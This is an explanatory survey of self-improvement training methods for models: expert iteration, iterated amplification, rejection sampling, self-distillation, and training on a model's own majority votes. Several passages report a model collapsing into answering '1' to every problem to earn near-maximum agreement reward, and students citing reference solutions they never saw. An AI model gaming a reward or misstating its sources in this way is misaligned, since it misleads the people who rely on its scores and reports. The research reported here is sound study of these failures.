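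Search, checking and extra context can each add information that a model trained only on its own outputs would lack, such as the rules of a game, a known answer or a human-written solution. Search and self-checking can help even without new information, because they use extra computation to extract what the weights already contain.

### Learning from a search

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called this kind of training expert iteration. The apprentice is a neural network that picks moves quickly. The expert is a slow search that uses the network for guidance. The network learns to imitate the search, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

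DeepMind developed the same idea independently for the board game Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the training loop of their program AlphaGo Zero:

1. A network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. Its weights are random at first.
2. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Each simulation follows moves that have led to good positions so far, with a bonus for moves that the network rates as likely and the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the evaluation to the average for every move on the path.
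3. The program converts the number of times the search tried each move into probabilities, samples its move from them and stores them with the position.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and the program attaches the result to every stored position.
5. The trainer updates the network to match the stored probabilities and results.
6. The updated network guides the next round of games.

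In an invented example, the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the search finds a strong reply to the first. The search tries the moves 240, 1,280 and 80 times, and the label is each move's share of those tries, or 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. By training on this label, the network learns to prefer the second move even when it doesn't search.

The trainer minimises

$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\ln p_a+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

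where $z$ is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), $v$ is the network's prediction of it, $\pi_a$ and $p_a$ are the probabilities that the search and the network give to move $a$, and the last term discourages large weights $\theta$. Only the search probabilities $\pi$ can go out of date, because they depend on the version of the network that guided the search. The result $z$ comes from the rules.

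The final AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when it simply played the move to which its network gave the highest probability. A 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time, so AlphaGo Zero was far stronger with search than without it. The rated games allowed five seconds per move, compared with about 0.4 seconds in training, so the search that produced the training labels was probably somewhat weaker than the search in the rated games.

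AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, applied nearly the same loop to chess and shogi as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program. AlphaZero always used the latest weights for self-play, whereas AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it beat the current one in at least 55% of games.

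In experiments with Hex, a simpler board game, Anthony and colleagues first trained a network to imitate a search that had no network to guide it. The network learned to play about as well as that search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When they then used the network to guide the search, the guided search won 97% of games against the unguided one. Doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search produced a win rate of only 56%, so extra computation alone couldn't explain the gain. Later in training, networks playing without search comfortably beat earlier networks playing with it.

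The form of the label also affected playing strength. One Hex network learned only which move the search chose, and another learned how often the search tried each move. They were about equally good at predicting the chosen move, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. Anthony and colleagues attribute this to the fuller label, which shows which mistakes matter because two moves of similar strength get similar shares of the search. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which applies expert iteration to language models, likewise treats the evidence a search gathers while comparing options as potential supervision.

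*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies expert iteration as approximate policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between improving a policy and fitting a model to the improved version. Expert iteration can therefore stall either because the search stops finding better moves than the network does, or because the network fails to learn what the search finds.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

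Many useful tasks, unlike Go, have no final score. For such tasks, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a version of the loop called iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, a person working with many copies of an AI assistant takes the place of the search. If asked whether a town should replace its bridge, the person might ask one copy about repair costs, another about traffic and a third about alternatives, then combine their answers. In the distillation step, the trainer teaches a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly. The person then works with copies of the new assistant, and the process repeats.

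Christiano hopes this can produce assistants that are highly capable and still aligned, meaning that they try to do what the person wants. The argument is an induction:

1. The first assistant is aligned and reasonably competent.
2. A person working with copies of an aligned assistant gives better answers than the assistant alone, and the team as a whole is still aligned.
3. Distillation preserves most of the team's ability and all of its alignment that matters.
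4. Each new assistant is therefore more capable than the last and still aligned.

One objection to step 2 is that a team of well-intentioned people could carry out a harmful plan without any of them recognising it, if each handles a small piece of the problem and nobody understands the whole. The team's ability may also be limited, since splitting up a question can't achieve more than the person could by thinking for an unlimited time. Christiano accepts that limit but expects people who think for long enough to reach good enough answers.

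The objection to step 3 is that errors compound. If each distillation preserved 99% of what mattered and nothing restored the rest, about 61% would remain after 50 rounds. AlphaGo Zero is partly protected because every game ends with a real result, but a team answering open-ended questions may have no such result to check against. Go is also an easier case because there is less to preserve. AlexMennen (2018) points out in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that people measure a Go program on a single scale and often don't distinguish its abilities from its alignment.

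Christiano replies that amplification can also remove errors. If three copies each make a mistake 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The team of copies should also be more capable than the assistant it is training, so it can examine the assistant's internal workings and look for inputs that make the assistant misbehave. Errors then accumulate only if distillation adds them faster than the team removes them. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and voting doesn't remove those. Christiano considers safe distillation very difficult, but hasn't seen a convincing reason to think it impossible.

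In 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network. A program took the person's place and broke each question into simpler ones. The model learned to answer the hard questions without any labelled examples of them. But these tasks have exact decompositions, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the method works on questions like the one about the bridge.

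### Keeping only the answers that pass a check

A simpler way to improve the labels is rejection sampling, in which the trainer samples many answers and keeps only those that pass a check. Zelikman and colleagues (2022) did this in STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. They started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and a set of questions with known answers. A few worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to write out its reasoning. Each round had four steps:

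1. The latest model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. The trainer keeps the reasoning that led to the known answer.
3. For the questions it got wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer as a hint. The trainer keeps the reasoning if it reaches that answer, and deletes the hint.
4. The trainer fine-tunes the original GPT-J on everything kept, and the result becomes the latest model.

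On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR scored 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for a GPT-J fine-tuned to give answers without reasoning. Leaving out the hints reduced the score to 68.8%.

Singh and colleagues (2023) simplified the method by leaving out the hints. In their version, ReST-EM, they sampled dozens of solutions to each problem and fine-tuned PaLM 2 models on those that passed an automatic check. The models continued to improve after the first round on competition maths, but on programming problems most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds made the results worse.

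A checker doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose a model solves 30% of problems, and a checker passes 95% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The share of right solutions among those that pass is

$$\frac{0.30\times0.95}{0.30\times0.95+0.70\times0.10}=\frac{0.285}{0.355}\approx80\%.$$

The filter multiplies the ratio of right to wrong solutions by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. If the model is right 30% of the time, about 80% of the solutions that pass will be right. On problems it solves in only 1% of attempts, that figure falls to about 9%. A training set that is 80% right overall can therefore be mostly wrong on the hardest problems, where the model has the most to learn.

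Repeating the process doesn't necessarily help either, because the next model has trained on the wrong solutions that the checker passed and may have learned to produce more of them. Suppose its solutions are also 80% right. If the checker still passed only 10% of the wrong ones, a second filtering would produce a set that was 97% right. But if all the model's mistakes are now of the kind the checker passes, the set will still be 80% right after filtering.

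### When the model checks its own work

The checker may be a program, a second model or the model itself. Yang and colleagues count all three as self-improvement as long as the loop runs automatically. A model can usefully check its own work if it is better at recognising right answers than at producing them. In Sudoku, for example, checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in.

Yuda Song and colleagues (2024) measure this advantage as the generation-verification gap, which is how much a model's average accuracy improves when its own judgements are used to filter or reweight its answers. If the checker in the example above were the model itself, accuracy would rise from 30% to 80%, a gap of 50 percentage points. The gap would be zero if the checker passed right and wrong solutions equally often. Song and colleagues found little or no gap on factual questions. This makes sense,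 because a model that doesn't know when a treaty took effect has no easy way to recognise the right date.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) describe self-improvement without outside feedback as "sharpening". In their account, training moves probability towards answers that the model already rates highly by some measure of its own, so that it later gives them without generating and comparing many candidates. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. Training it on its most common answer could raise its accuracy from 40% to nearly 100%. If it instead gave the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the same training would push its accuracy towards zero, which is how majority-vote collapse happens.

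Sharpening can make a model much more reliable, but it needs the right answer to have a reasonable probability to begin with.

### What filtering can't fix

Even a perfect checker can't supply a solution that the model never produces. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, there is a 53% chance that 64 attempts will all fail. If each has a 0.1% chance, that rises to 94%. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time will contribute about 58 solutions from 64 attempts. Problems the model can already solve would otherwise fill the training set, so Singh and colleagues kept at most ten solutions per problem.

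A check on the final answer also misses faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer by chance. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 30% of multiple-choice questions and guesses among five options on the rest. It guesses correctly on another 14% of the questions, so about a third of the solutions that pass contain no sound reasoning. STaR's hints can make this worse, because a model given the answer can write a plausible argument for it.

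This is one reason to choose the starting point for each round of training carefully. Zelikman and colleagues retrained from the original GPT-J every time to avoid overfitting, and Singh and colleagues also returned to their base model. A bad habit can pass from one round to the next through the weights or through the training text. Starting again from the base model blocks the first route but not the second, because the latest model still writes the text. However, text that shows the habit must pass the checker again in every round. Anthony and colleagues also reinitialised their Hex network in each iteration, although their labels came from a search.

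### Giving the labeller extra context

STaR's hints help the model write a better solution, which then becomes training text. In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the student attempts the problem without help. The teacher is a copy of the same model that can see a correct solution. It supplies probabilities for each token of the student's attempt and writes no text itself. A model can thus learn from its own earlier checkpoint, even if that checkpoint is no better at solving problems unaided.

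Let $x$ be a problem, $c$ the extra context, $y$ the student's attempt and $y_{<t}$ the part of it before token $t$. If $p_\theta$ is the student and $p_0$ the model before training, the trainer minimises

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D\Big(p_0(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

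where $D$ is a divergence such as KL. The student's text is always fresh. The labels come from a model that gets older relative to the student as training continues, although some variants update the teacher.

Song and Zheng describe two methods that give the teacher other kinds of context. SDFT provides an expert demonstration, while SDPO provides feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message from a failed program. With this feedback, the teacher can reassess an early step based on what happened later.

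In OPSD, the student can gain only so much from the teacher passing on information about the solution, though this is the obvious explanation for the method's success. If the solution shows that the answer is 14, the teacher will give "14" a higher probability after the words "So there are". Learning to write "14" there won't help the student with the next problem unless it also learns something more general.

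### What the teacher passes on

*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the benefit came from knowing the solution by showing the teacher a worked solution to a different problem. The teacher's prompt made clear that the example was neither a solution nor a hint for the student's problem. If the benefit came from knowing the solution, it should have disappeared.

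Instead, the method worked about as well or better. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 28.5% to 45.0% when the teacher saw the correct solution, and to 55.8% when it saw a solution to another problem. Ichihara and colleagues then varied the context for Qwen3-4B, with these results:

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
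|---|---|---|---|
| (Model before training) | 23.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| Nothing | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| The correct final answer | 18.7% | 17.9% | 9.2% |
| The full solution | 30.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| A solution to another maths problem, varied each time | 31.5% | 30.6% | 16.1% |
| The same algebra solution every time | 35.8% | 31.9% | 17.7% |
| That algebra solution with a mistake added | 36.0% | 34.9% | 18.0% |
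| A worked solution to 1 + 1 | 5.2% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% | 20.2% | 8.7% |

A single algebra solution, even one with a wrong answer, was more useful than the solution to the problem at hand. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from how a worked solution changes the teacher's behaviour. A maths example might, for instance, make the teacher set out its argument in a certain way or stop at the right time. Answer lengths offer some support for the second possibility. Answers averaged 19,029 tokens when the teacher had seen the 1 + 1 example and 6,428 when it had seen the algebra solution, and many answers in the physics condition repeated endlessly.

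In the second row of the table, accuracy fell almost to zero, even though the teacher had the same weights and information as the student and so should initially have provided no training signal. Some other part of the training recipe may be harmful, and a good example may work partly by counteracting it. Each condition had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

The extra context doesn't always have to match the problem, but its form matters. Song and Zheng report that in work on teachers guided by marking criteria, the student improved even when the criteria were generic or randomly swapped between problems. In another study, showing the teacher raw attempts at earlier problems made the student worse at maths, while showing it short lessons extracted from those attempts helped.

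It is also unclear how far these students learned to solve new problems. For Qwen3-1.7B, using other problems' solutions raised average accuracy but slightly lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 12 attempts, as the sharpening account predicts. Both measures rose for the larger models, but that doesn't prove they gained new abilities, because both can also rise when a model gets more reliable at problems it could already occasionally solve. For example, if its chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 2% to 6.5%, its chance of at least one success in 12 rises from 22% to 55%.

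### Models that already reason at length

The students in Ichihara and colleagues' experiments answered with their "thinking" mode switched off. Thinking models write long passages of reasoning in which they try approaches, check them and change course. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied OPSD to five such models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families, and all five got worse. Average accuracy over three maths competitions fell most for Qwen3-1.7B, from 37.2% to 30.8%, and least for OLMo-7B-Think, from 61.2% to 60.4%.

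The extra context seems to cause the loss. When Qwen3-1.7B instead learned from the larger Qwen3-8B, which saw only the problem, its accuracy rose to 39.2%. When Qwen3-8B also saw the solution, with the rest of the training unchanged, the student's accuracy fell to 35.0%. Showing the teacher only the final answer lowered accuracy less than showing it the full solution. Turning off thinking during training also avoided the loss. Qwen3-4B then scored 59.0% with thinking turned back on for the test, close to its original 59.1%.

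A teacher that can see the solution has little need for words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe", which often mark the point where a model starts to correct a mistake or consider an alternative. Kaur and colleagues found that showing the teacher the solution made it give these words much lower probabilities. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the teacher rated a "but" about 330,000 times less likely than the student did. The students also came to use such words less. When Qwen3-1.7B trained with the larger teacher that saw solutions, its use of "wait" fell from 3.9 to 2.5 times per thousand tokens, whereas training without solutions left it at 3.8.

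The student thus learns the teacher's confidence without having the solution that justified it. With the solution in its prompt, the teacher wrote much shorter answers and remained highly accurate. The OPSD students also wrote shorter answers. This often helped with a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but hurt with 32,000 or more, when the original models had room to correct themselves. The 4,096-token limit on training attempts can't fully explain the harm, because learning from Qwen3-8B without solutions helped under the same limit. Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the loss of hesitation caused the loss of accuracy.

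Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, found another side effect, in which students sometimes justified a step by citing a reference solution they couldn't see, presumably because the teacher's predictions had favoured such phrases. Chen and colleagues tried to fix both problems by altering the teacher's internal activations while it scored the student's text. They suppressed a pattern linked to mentioning the reference and strengthened one linked to reconsidering. The resulting students scored higher than those trained with ordinary OPSD, and hesitated and cited non-existent references about as often as the original model.

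## How often to update the model that writes the labels

Suppose a model answers a certain yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. To label the question without knowing the answer, a trainer samples three answers from the model and takes the majority. If each sample is right with probability $p$, the label is right with probability

$$f(p)=p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

because either all three samples are right or exactly two are. For $p=0.6$ this gives 0.648. Assume that the student learns to give each answer as often as the labels do, so its own accuracy becomes 65%. If the trainer makes the student the next labeller and repeats the process, accuracy goes from 60% to 65, 72, 80 and 90%. On a question that the model answers correctly 40% of the time, the same process takes accuracy from 40% to 35, 28, 20 and 10%. If the original model remains the labeller throughout, the student stops after one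 round in both cases, at 65% and 35%, because the labels keep the same proportions however long training lasts.

The trainer can also update the labeller every second round, or blend the old labeller with the newest student. Another option is to run the loop for four rounds, reset the student to its starting weights, and use the model trained for four rounds to label its data. The table shows the same formula applied to each schedule, treating the blend as an equal average of the two models' predictions.

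| Labeller | Accuracy after rounds 1 to 4, starting from 60% | Starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen original | 65, 65, 65, 65 | 35, 35, 35, 35 |
| Renewed every second round | 65, 65, 72, 72 | 35, 35, 28, 28 |
| Moving average | 65, 68, 72, 77 | 35, 32, 28, 23 |
| Renewed every round | 65, 72, 80, 90 | 35, 28, 20, 10 |
| Later checkpoint | 97, 97, 97, 97 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |

How often the labeling model is updated affects how fast the trained model changes, but its starting accuracy determines whether it gets better or worse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a general version of this result for reinforcement learning. If the reward is agreement with the majority, training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

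Taking more votes lowers accuracy on the second question. The majority of three samples is right 35% of the time, the majority of nine 27%, and the majority of 101 about 2%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates two kinds of error. The error from unlucky draws shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, but extra samples can't remove the error that comes from the model preferring the wrong answer. A trainer generally can't detect this second error without outside information, because a confident wrong majority looks just like a confident right one.

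When a trainer updates the labeller between rounds, each round tends to improve the model less than the last. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* reports three rounds of self-training for Gemma 3 4B on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying. First-attempt accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, then 43.3%, then 44.1%. The share of puzzles the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%, so the training mostly made the model more consistent on puzzles it could already sometimes solve.

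### A model trained on its own majority votes

Shafayat and colleagues (2025) tested a labeller that changes with every update. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning without the true answers. For each problem, the current model wrote 32 solutions, and a solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one. For comparison, they ran the same training with the true answers.

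The outcome depended on the training problems. On MATH-12K, a set of competition problems, and on AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, training on the votes worked about as well as training on the true answers. The votes became more accurate early in training, so updating the labeller improved the labels for a time. On the harder DAPO collection, accuracy on three held-out competition sets rose to a peak and then collapsed, while the model trained on the true answers kept improving. After 1,200 training updates, the model trained on votes answered every problem with the number 1, surrounded by incoherent text. Answering this way earns nearly the maximum reward because all the solutions agree. Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on the DAPO problems.

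Shafayat and colleagues then fixed the labels before training began, using the original model's most common answer to each problem, and rewarded solutions that matched. On these problems, training was much more stable than with updated labels, and accuracy was comparable to what those had achieved.

The stored answers probably kept training stable by removing the shortcut. A model that always answers 1 gets full reward from a labeller that also always answers 1, but with stored labels it is rewarded only where the stored answer is 1. Cleaner labels can't explain the stability, because the stored answers included all the mistakes in the original model's votes. Storing one winning answer per problem also left room for improvement. The frozen labeller in the opening example produces a mixture of right and wrong labels for the same question, but here each problem has a single label, so the accuracy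 of a single attempt can rise towards the accuracy of the original model's vote.

Shafayat and colleagues also found two ways to keep the labeller current. The first was to stop training early. Accuracy peaked at almost the same update on every held-out test, so a labelled validation set of 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to show when to stop. The second was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, judged either by the true answers or by how strongly the original model agreed with itself. The model then trained for three passes without collapsing and did about as well as one trained on the whole collection with true answers. But its answers soon matched its own majority answer about 90% of the time, which left little to learn from, and they acknowledge that longer training could still end in collapse.

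The same thing happened faster when the model trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. It settled on one answer to nearly every problem and then stopped changing, because a problem provides no training signal when all attempts at it earn the same reward. Its accuracy stayed high.

### How a wrong majority reinforces itself

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) reports the same rise and fall in a range of methods that compute the reward from the current model, including several that reward confidence instead of agreement. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its correctness, and much less on engineering choices. The paper proposes using the number of updates before collapse as a low-compute test of how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with true answers.

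Confidence matches correctness worst on hard problems. Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex reasoning problems are often in the minority, so voting penalises the rare solutions the model could learn most from. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* adds that a self-rewarding model tends to over-reward its wrong answers more than it under-rewards its right ones, and that this is harder for training to correct when the reward follows the model's own predictions more closely.

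Majority-vote collapse may do narrower damage than the scores suggest, though. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after they collapsed while training on maths. All of them got much worse on four maths benchmarks. Models that had been rewarding their own confidence also got worse at programming and general knowledge questions, but the model trained on majority votes scored about the same on those as before. Its reasoning remained largely structured, and the errors were mostly in the final answer. Shafayat and colleagues saw a more severe collapse, into incoherent text, after 1,200 updates, perhaps because their runs had gone further.

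### Why many wrong votes do little harm

Majority-vote training often turns a wrong majority into a right one, although the opening example, which treats each question separately, implies that it never should. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite a run in which majority-vote training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own 64-sample vote on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. In their own runs, the majority on held-out problems changed from wrong to right about three times as often as it would from resampling alone.

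Their explanation is that the trainer adds up the changes calculated from every problem in a batch and applies the total to one shared set of weights. With batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so the other problems' contributions could outweigh the effect of a wrong label. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, and the update calculated from the votes still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

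This works only if the errors don't all push the weights the same way. If 100 wrong labels each push the weights one unit in unrelated directions, the total push is about 10 units, compared with 100 units if they all push in the same direction. Correct labels share a direction to some extent, because sound reasoning on one problem resembles sound reasoning on another, so their total push grows faster with batch size than that of unrelated errors.

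Random errors are the easiest case to work out. Let $G$ be the update that the true rewards would produce, and suppose the trainer flips each reward with probability $\varepsilon$. A flipped reward reverses that solution's contribution once the trainer has subtracted the average, so the expected update is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,G-\varepsilon\,G=(1-2\varepsilon)\,G.$$

Flipping 30% of the rewards at random shortens the update to 40% of its original length, but it still points in the right direction. Wilson and colleagues confirmed this on real models. When they instead flipped the same share by choosing the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, the update no longer pointed in the right direction.

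They then measured whether majority-vote errors were more like the random flips or the systematic ones. On five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the errors had no more of a common direction than purely random rewards would. After they corrected for the noise from sampling a limited number of problems, the updates from votes and from true answers pointed the same way, within the margin of error, at every checkpoint they examined. Training on true answers still produced the better model on held-out problems, evidently because small differences add up over a run.

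This account also fits the collapse on the DAPO problems. Answering 1 to everything is an error that can occur on every problem, and once the labels for a few problems reward it, each further update strengthens it on all of them. Frozen labels may be wrong just as often, but their mistakes differ from problem to problem. When choosing a schedule, the number of wrong labels may therefore matter less than whether updating the labeller lets its mistakes become the same across problems. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail when a model has a widespread misconception, or when training returns to the same problems until their individual errors accumulate. The second prediction is slightly at odds with He and colleagues' finding that small data sets avoid collapse even if all the initial majorities are wrong. However, a model whose answers to a few problems quickly become consistent may stop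 learning before the errors accumulate.

### Adding a check from outside

Using a tool to remove wrong answers before the vote can make the student's accuracy rise instead of fall. For the earlier question that the model answers correctly 40% of the time, suppose a program checks the arithmetic in each solution and passes 90% of the right solutions and 30% of the wrong ones. This triples the ratio of right to wrong, so about 67% of the solutions that pass are right. A majority vote of three such solutions is right 74% of the time, so the student's accuracy rises in the next round instead of falling to 35%. Right solutions become the majority here as long as the tool passes them more than 1.5 times as often as wrong ones. The tool doesn't help with errors it can't detect, such as using the wrong formula but doing the arithmetic correctly.

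Early evidence from He and colleagues suggests that checks of this general kind avoid the rise and fall. They studied self-verification on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and training continued to improve the model without the collapse they saw when rewards came from agreement or confidence. A code interpreter can also do the checking. In Absolute Zero (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a model writes programming problems for itself to solve, and an interpreter runs the code to determine whether its solutions are right, so there is no labelling model to update.

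True labels can also guide updates to the teacher, the model that writes the labels. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham, 2021) trained an image classifier with a teacher that changed continually in response to its student's results on labelled images. Training reinforced pseudo-labels that improved those results. The method reached 90.2% accuracy on ImageNet, 1.6 percentage points above the previous best. This keeps the teacher current, and testing the student against true labels can expose the teacher's mistakes even when the student agrees with them.

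### Moving-average teachers

Researchers were already looking for a compromise between frozen and current labellers before they trained language models on their own output. Laine and Aila (2017) kept a running average of an image classifier's past predictions for each training image and used it as the target. Each image's average was updated only once per pass through the data. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) avoided this delay with the Mean Teacher, which averages the student's weights instead of its predictions. The teacher can then change at every update and label any image, even one it hasn't seen before.

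Let $\theta_t$ be the student's weights after update $t$ and $\phi_t$ the teacher's. After each update, the trainer sets

$$\phi_t=\alpha\,\theta_t+(1-\alpha)\,\phi_{t-1}$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number such as 0.02. Substituting the formula into itself gives

$$\phi_t=\alpha\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}(1-\alpha)^k\,\theta_{t-k}+(1-\alpha)^t\,\theta_0.$$

The student's version from $k$ updates ago therefore has a weight of $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$, and in a long run the average age of the versions in the mixture is

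$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}k\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\approx\frac1\alpha.$$

If the student moves at a steady speed in one direction, the teacher stays exactly that many updates behind. In a short run, the teacher also retains much of the starting model, as the table shows for three settings.

| $\alpha$ | Average age in a long run | Starting model's share after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
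| 0.01 | 99 updates | 37% |
| 0.02 | 49 updates | 13% |
| 0.05 | 19 updates | 0.6% |

Copying the student into the teacher every 99 updates would also give an average age of 49 updates. But each copy would include the student's random fluctuation at that moment, and the labels would change abruptly with every new copy. The moving average changes only slightly with each update and cancels part of the noise.

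Speech recognition researchers tried the same schedules in turn. *Self-Training for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) used fixed labellers. An ensemble of four models transcribed unlabelled recordings, filters removed typical errors, and a new model trained on the transcripts. On noisy speech, this cut the word error rate by 33.9% relative to a baseline trained on 100 hours of labelled recordings. Later researchers wanted the transcripts to improve as the student did. slimIPL, by Likhomanenko and colleagues (2020), keeps a cache of recordings, each with the transcript the model produced when the recording was added. The student trains on the cache, and newly transcribed recordings gradually replace the old ones. The labels therefore come from many recent versions of the model, which steadies training much as a moving average would, without a second set of weights. A larger cache or slower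 replacement makes the labels older. Momentum pseudo-labelling, by Higuchi and colleagues (2021), applies the Mean Teacher's formula directly, so an averaged model writes the transcripts for the current one.

Researchers have since applied the idea to reinforcement learning on majority votes. One of the two versions of *Co-rewarding* takes its pseudo-labels from a slowly updated teacher to make it harder for the student to get reward through a trivial shortcut. If the student starts answering 1 to every question, the teacher's labels will differ for a while, so those answers will get little reward during that time. The opening table suggests that on questions where the model already favors the wrong answer, a moving average slows the decline but doesn't prevent it.

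### Frozen, current and averaged teachers compared

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, compared three schedules for updating the teacher in SDFT, in which a copy of the model that sees an expert demonstration supplies token probabilities for the student's own text. Training was stable when the original model remained the teacher throughout, but the student ended up consistently weaker. When the current student was the teacher, training became severely unstable and diverged. Using a moving average of the student's parameters as the teacher was stable and gave the best final performance. Their main experiments used values of $\alpha$, the fraction of the current student mixed into the average at each update, between 0.01 and 0.05, so in a long run the teacher would lag the student by about 20 to 100 updates.

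The current teacher fails because of a feedback loop. Suppose a random fluctuation in one update makes the student slightly more likely to write "therefore". A frozen teacher's prediction doesn't change, so the next update pulls the student back. If the teacher has the same weights as the student, its prediction moves too, and the fluctuation becomes part of the target. The student also writes the text, so later updates train on more passages that contain the word. An averaged teacher at first takes on only a hundredth to a twentieth of each change, which leaves time for later updates to pull the student back.

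With the averaged teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 32.1% to 70.2% on chemistry questions, compared with 66.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations. Its score for choosing the right software tool for a request rose from 42.9% to 70.6%, compared with 63.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. These figures measure the whole method, and only the separate comparison of teachers gives evidence about how often to update the teacher.

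Freezing the labeller lowered accuracy here but not for Shafayat and colleagues, probably because their labels were final answers rather than token probabilities. A stored final answer stays valid when the style of the solution changes. Token probabilities depend on the preceding text, so a frozen teacher has to score reasoning that it might never have produced, and its scores pull each step back towards its own style. The older the teacher, the more of the student's real progress it scores as error. Freezing would therefore be a better choice for answers than for token probabilities, though nobody has compared the two on the same task with the same model.

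Training does not always diverge when the teacher is the current model. *Train Ahead, Distill Back* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists published self-distillation methods with frozen, averaged and current teachers, so some developers have evidently made the current model work as a teacher. The size of the updates and the choice of divergence measure may affect how quickly a fluctuation grows.

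### Learning from a later checkpoint

Frozen, averaged and current teachers all have weights that are at least as old as the student's. Zhang and colleagues turned this round and let a model learn from its own future. Their method, which also gives the teacher a solution that the student can't see, works as follows:

1. The trainer runs ordinary self-distillation for a short time and freezes the improved model.
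2. The trainer returns the student to its original weights.
3. For each problem, the student writes several attempts, and the trainer picks an incorrect one to train on.
4. The later model writes its own solution. If its answer is right, the later model sees that solution and supplies token probabilities for the student's attempt.
5. If its answer is wrong, the original model does the job, with a correct attempt by the student or a reference solution to guide it.

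The experiments used Qwen3 models trained with thinking switched off and averaged accuracy over three maths competitions. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 16.7% before training, 27.5% after ordinary self-distillation with the original model as teacher, and 41.3% with the later teacher. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 20.8%, 48.8% and 64.4%. Those runs used eight attempts per problem and solutions written by the models. With one attempt per problem and a reference solution from the training set, the later teacher helped less, raising the score from 24.6% to 27.4% for the smaller model and from 37.2% to 44.2% for the larger.

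A later teacher might help simply because it writes better solutions. To test this, Zhang and colleagues varied the teacher and the source of the solution separately for the smaller model.

| Teacher | Who wrote the solution it saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | The student | 27.5% |
| Original model | The later model | 23.3% |
| Later model | Nobody (no solution shown) | 23.2% |
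| Later model | The student | 34.1% |
| Later model | The later model | 41.3% |

The original model did worse with the later model's solutions than with the student's, even though the later model's should have been at least as good. The later model did best with its own solutions. A teacher seems to make better use of solutions similar to what it would have written, so updating only the solutions or only the teacher loses much of the benefit.

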